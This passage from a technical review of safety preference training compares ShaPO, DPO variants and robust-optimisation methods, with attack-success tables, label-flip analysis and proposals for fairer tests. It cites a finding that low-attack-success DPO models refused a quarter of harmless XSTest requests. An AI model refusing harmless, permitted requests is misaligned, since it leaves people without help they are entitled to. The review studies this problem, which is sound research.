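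Their method, ShaPO (sharpness-aware preference optimisation), looks for flat solutions in the part of the network most closely related to safety:

1. Train a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell safe answers from unsafe ones using the hidden states of the model's last layer. The language model itself stays fixed, and the result is a direction $p$ in the space of hidden states.
2. Compare $p$ with the vector that each neuron in the network's feed-forward layers adds to the hidden state. Select the 1% of neurons whose vectors are most closely aligned with $p$, in either direction.
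3. Compute the gradient $g_S$ of the preference loss for the selected parameters and move them a distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest: $\epsilon_S = \rho\, g_S / \lVert g_S \rVert$.
4. Compute the gradient at the perturbed parameters, and use it to update all of the original parameters.

For two selected parameters with a gradient of (3, 4) and $\rho = 0.1$, the perturbation is (0.06, 0.08), which raises the loss by about 0.5. The update then reduces the loss at the perturbed point. Because this needs a second pass through the network, Yang and colleagues perturb the parameters only once every five training steps.

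They selected neurons because perturbing fewer than 0.5% of them accounted for over 80% of the worst-case increase in loss. It is less clear what the probe detects. When they translated its direction into tokens, most of the top 20 for LLaMA-3.2-3B were obscenities or insults, and many of those for LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B had no obvious connection with safety. The probe may respond partly to crude wording.

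The token-level version, ShaPO-T, applies these steps to a loss such as DPO or Dr.DPO. The reward-level version, ShaPO-R, applies them to the soft-target loss. Yang and colleagues trained four base models on 30,000 pairs from *PKU-SafeRLHF* and tested them on four other safety benchmarks. The table gives the attack success rates they report, averaged over these benchmarks and two judge models:

| Training | Pythia-2.8B | LLaMA-3.2-3B | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
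|---|---|---|---|---|
| cDPO | 41.9% | 19.1% | 30.7% | 21.3% |
| DPO | 41.2% | 8.6% | 22.9% | 14.4% |
| IPO | 42.6% | 8.5% | 20.4% | 14.0% |
| rDPO | 39.7% | 3.3% | 4.0% | 3.2% |
| Dr.DPO | 23.9% | 1.2% | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| ShaPO-T | 7.7% | 0.6% | 1.4% | 0.4% |
| ShaPO-R | 6.9% | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.6% |

Both versions of ShaPO had lower attack success than every other method on all four models. Neither level was consistently better. ShaPO-R did better on Pythia and LLaMA-3-8B, and ShaPO-T did better on the other two, always by less than a point. The reported averages are not simple means of the benchmark results, probably because larger benchmarks count for more, so they are best compared only within a table.

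Training takes longer with ShaPO than with DPO. On two H100 processors, training LLaMA-3-8B took 46 minutes with DPO and its variants, 89 with ShaPO-T and 99 with ShaPO-R. For Pythia, the times were 16, 21 and 30 minutes. These figures exclude training a reward model, because Yang and colleagues used an existing one.

### What made the models safer

The table above overstates how much the perturbation contributes, because both ShaPO rows seem to build on Dr.DPO. The ShaPO-R results for LLaMA-3-8B match those of a version based on Dr.DPO in a separate experiment. That experiment separates the changes, using one judge, MD-Judge, on the same unfamiliar benchmarks:

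| Starting loss | Alone | With reward targets | With reward targets and perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 28.78% | 17.33% | 15.98% |
| Dr.DPO | 3.72% | 2.25% | 1.30% |

Replacing DPO with Dr.DPO cut attack success by 25 points, while adding reward targets to DPO cut it by 11. Dr.DPO without a reward model was also much safer than DPO with both reward targets and perturbation. In this experiment, changing how the loss handles doubtful labels therefore mattered more than changing the objective's level.

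Reward targets still helped. They reduced the rate by about 40% in relative terms for both losses when measured with MD-Judge. With the other judge, the relative reduction was 58% for DPO and 22% for Dr.DPO, where the rate was already below half a percent. Some of this benefit may come from extra information rather than the level of the objective, because the cost model that supplied the targets had also learned from harm labels, which DPO does not use.

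Selective perturbation alone had a small effect on plain DPO, lowering attack success on unfamiliar benchmarks from 28.78% to 26.31%. Perturbing every parameter lowered it to 26.83%, so careful selection accounted for about half a point of the reduction. Perturbing random neurons lowered it only to 28.56%. On test prompts from the training dataset, selective perturbation slightly raised attack success, from 26.57% to 27.32%.

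Yang and colleagues also report that safer models had flatter losses. The largest curvature they measured was 15.0 for DPO, 9.5 for Dr.DPO and 6.2 for ShaPO-T. But a logistic loss flattens as margins grow. Its second derivative at margin $m$ is $\sigma(m)\,\sigma(-m)$, which falls from 0.25 at a margin of 0 to 0.045 at a margin of 3. Some of the flatness may therefore result from wider margins rather than being a separate cause of safety.

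Dr.DPO and rDPO helped surprisingly much on data without added errors. The original labels may contain mistakes, but another explanation is that some losses trained the models further. On the same pair, rDPO always pushes the model harder than DPO does, and cDPO pushes it less hard. On all four models, attack success was highest with cDPO, lower with DPO and lowest with rDPO, as we would expect if this explanation were right. Yang and colleagues used the same learning rate and $\beta$ for every method, so DPO might have come closer to Dr.DPO and rDPO with settings tuned for it.

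A stronger push towards refusals can also make a model refuse harmless requests, and neither the main experiments nor the appendix tests this. Yang and colleagues argue that ShaPO does not make models too conservative, because win rates rose as attack success fell. But they measured those win rates on prompts from the safety dataset and treated higher ones as a sign of greater safety. In Cherednichenko and Klypa's study, DPO models with low attack success refused a quarter of XSTest's harmless requests. A model with an attack success rate below 1% could have the same problem.

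### Why added flips cannot affect the soft target

Yang and colleagues also tested wrong labels by swapping the answers in up to 40% of the training pairs, using Pythia-2.8B and LLaMA-3.2-3B, and measuring win rates on unaltered data. DPO's win rate fell sharply as more pairs were swapped, while Dr.DPO and similar losses declined less. ShaPO-R had the highest win rate at every proportion of swapped pairs.

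The formula for the soft-target loss guarantees much of this result. Both the target $t$ and the policy's preference probability $p$ come from applying $\sigma$ to a difference between the two answers' scores. Swapping the two answers reverses the sign of both differences. Since $\sigma(-z) = 1 - \sigma(z)$, $t$ becomes $1-t$ and $p$ becomes $1-p$. The loss after the swap is

$$-(1-t)\log(1-p) - t\log p$$

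which is the original loss with its two terms in the opposite order. With $t = 0.88$ and $p = 0.73$, it is 0.434 either way. The DPO loss for the same $p$ would be 0.315 with the correct label and 1.309 with the wrong one.

The soft-target loss therefore uses only the two answers and the reward model's scores, not the dataset's label, so flipping every label would leave the gradients unchanged. Dr.DPO's reweighting would not change this, because it depends only on each pair's loss. Flipped labels could still affect ShaPO-R through another part of training, such as earlier fine-tuning on the chosen answers.

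Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage comes from a reward signal independent of the corrupted labels. DPO was trained with up to 40% of its labels wrong, while ShaPO-R used a reward model trained on unaltered *PKU-SafeRLHF* labels. The test shows that a good reward model can replace bad labels, which is useful to developers who already have one, but it does not show that a reward model withstands wrong labels in its own training data. Fisch and colleagues give the same warning about their distillation method, which needs a reliable reward model that developers may have to train on noisy preferences.

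### A fair test of label noise

A fair test would flip the labels and then train both the reward model and the token-level policies on the result. It should include rDPO and Dr.DPO as well as DPO, and measure over-refusal as well as attack success. Running DPO on labels from the clean reward model would also help. If this version of DPO matched ShaPO-R, the clean information would explain ShaPO-R's advantage, rather than the soft target.

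Chowdhury and colleagues ran a similar test in 2024, though not on safety. They had GPT-2 Large complete film reviews and used a sentiment classifier as the true reward. They flipped 40% of the labels on 10,000 pairs and used this kind of data to train both DPO policies and the reward models for PPO. The table gives the average true reward of the trained policies. With correct labels, both methods reached 0.99.

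| Method | Standard loss | Conservative loss (as in cDPO) | Corrected loss (as in rDPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| PPO with a reward model | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

In this experiment, the reward model alone did not protect PPO from wrong labels. Correcting the reward model's training loss raised PPO's reward by 0.16, and the same correction raised DPO's by 0.11. The conservative loss helped PPO but made DPO worse. The comparison between the levels is uncertain, because DPO's reward was only 0.72 partway through training and PPO depends heavily on its settings. Results from such a small model on film reviews may also not carry over to safety training. Still, the experiment does not support the claim that reward-level training resists wrong labels.

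Theoretical results for simple models are similar. Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, analyse RLHF and DPO under linear assumptions and reduce both to estimating the parameters of a logistic regression. They study labels that an adversary corrupts and labels that annotators randomise to protect their privacy. For both methods, learning is harder when the adversary corrupts the labels after they are randomised than before. *RE-PO* likewise treats wrong labels as a problem for preference training in general, including RLHF.

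Real networks are not linear, so an explicit reward model could still have an advantage. Under Chowdhury and colleagues' bounds, 10,000 pairs with a 20% flip rate are about as informative as 3,600 correctly labelled ones. Shi and colleagues found that explicit reward models learned preferences better than DPO's implicit reward when data was scarce, so noise might indirectly favour the reward level. Training both kinds of reward on the same flipped labels could settle this.

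Random flips are also easier to handle than the errors people usually make. Suppose annotators miss the harm in spying instructions that come with a convincing excuse, and mislabel 70% of the pairs that contain them. A reward model or DPO policy trained on those labels would prefer the instructions. rDPO with an assumed flip rate of 20% would favour them even more strongly, and Dr.DPO would give less weight to the correctly labelled minority.

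Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) studied more realistic errors by collecting demonstrations and comparisons from small language models and from people under time pressure. Supervised fine-tuning remained partly effective, but DPO did not improve the model further. This result is a reason not to rely on DPO when tasks are hard to judge, but it does not show that a reward model trained on the same comparisons would do better.

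### Training for unfamiliar prompts

Distributionally robust optimisation is the usual theoretical approach to unfamiliar data. It trains a model on whichever reweighting of the training data gives the highest loss, within some distance of the original. Suppose a batch has four equally weighted pairs with losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 2.0, which average 0.7. If a quarter of the total weight can be shifted, the loss rises most when all the weight on the pair with the lowest loss moves to the pair with the highest. The weights become 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, and the loss rises to 1.175. A model that does well on this loss should cope better if difficult prompts are more common in use than in training.

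Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, applied this to reward-model training, to policy optimisation against a reward model, and to DPO. They trained 2- and 7-billion-parameter models on one preference dataset and tested them on two other datasets. Performance on unfamiliar tasks improved in all three cases, most clearly on reasoning. Under linear assumptions, their guarantees for DPO and the reward model require similar amounts of data. But RLHF also needs a policy stage, where the bound requires 16 times as many samples per step to halve the error, compared with 4 times for DPO.

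Other methods address changes in people's preferences rather than in prompts. For example, a dataset may come mostly from one group of annotators whose preferences differ from those of users. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) trains DPO against a range of possible preference distributions around the one in the data. *DPO-PRO* argues that many such methods are too cautious and require too much computation. It allows only the preference labels to vary, which amounts to penalising DPO for overconfidence when the evidence for a preference is weak.

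Some methods combine the levels. In *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF*, Jin, Hu and Paschalidis (2026) use PPO with a reward for each token, based on how much more likely a DPO-trained model makes that token than the reference model does. At the end of the answer, they add a reward model's score for the whole answer. Their method, DRTO, then gives more weight to sampled answers with a high training loss. After training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 maths examples, they report improvements of 9.17% on GSM8K and 2.49% on MathQA, two maths benchmarks that differ from the training data. They did not test safety, so their results don't show whether DRTO would help a model recognise unfamiliar harmful requests.

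The remedies for unfamiliar prompts and for wrong labels can work against each other. Mandal and colleagues give more weight to pairs with a high loss, while Dr.DPO gives them less. Wu and colleagues also derive Dr.DPO from distributionally robust optimisation and describe it as guarding against the worst case, but its formula favours the reweighting with the lowest loss. A high loss can mean that the label is wrong or that the pair shows a rare kind of harm that the model has not learned. Developers cannot tell which from the loss alone, so they need other evidence, such as a second round of annotation for the pairs with the highest losses. A reward model trained on separate, carefully checked data could also help to sort these pairs, whether the policy's own loss is token-level or reward-level.
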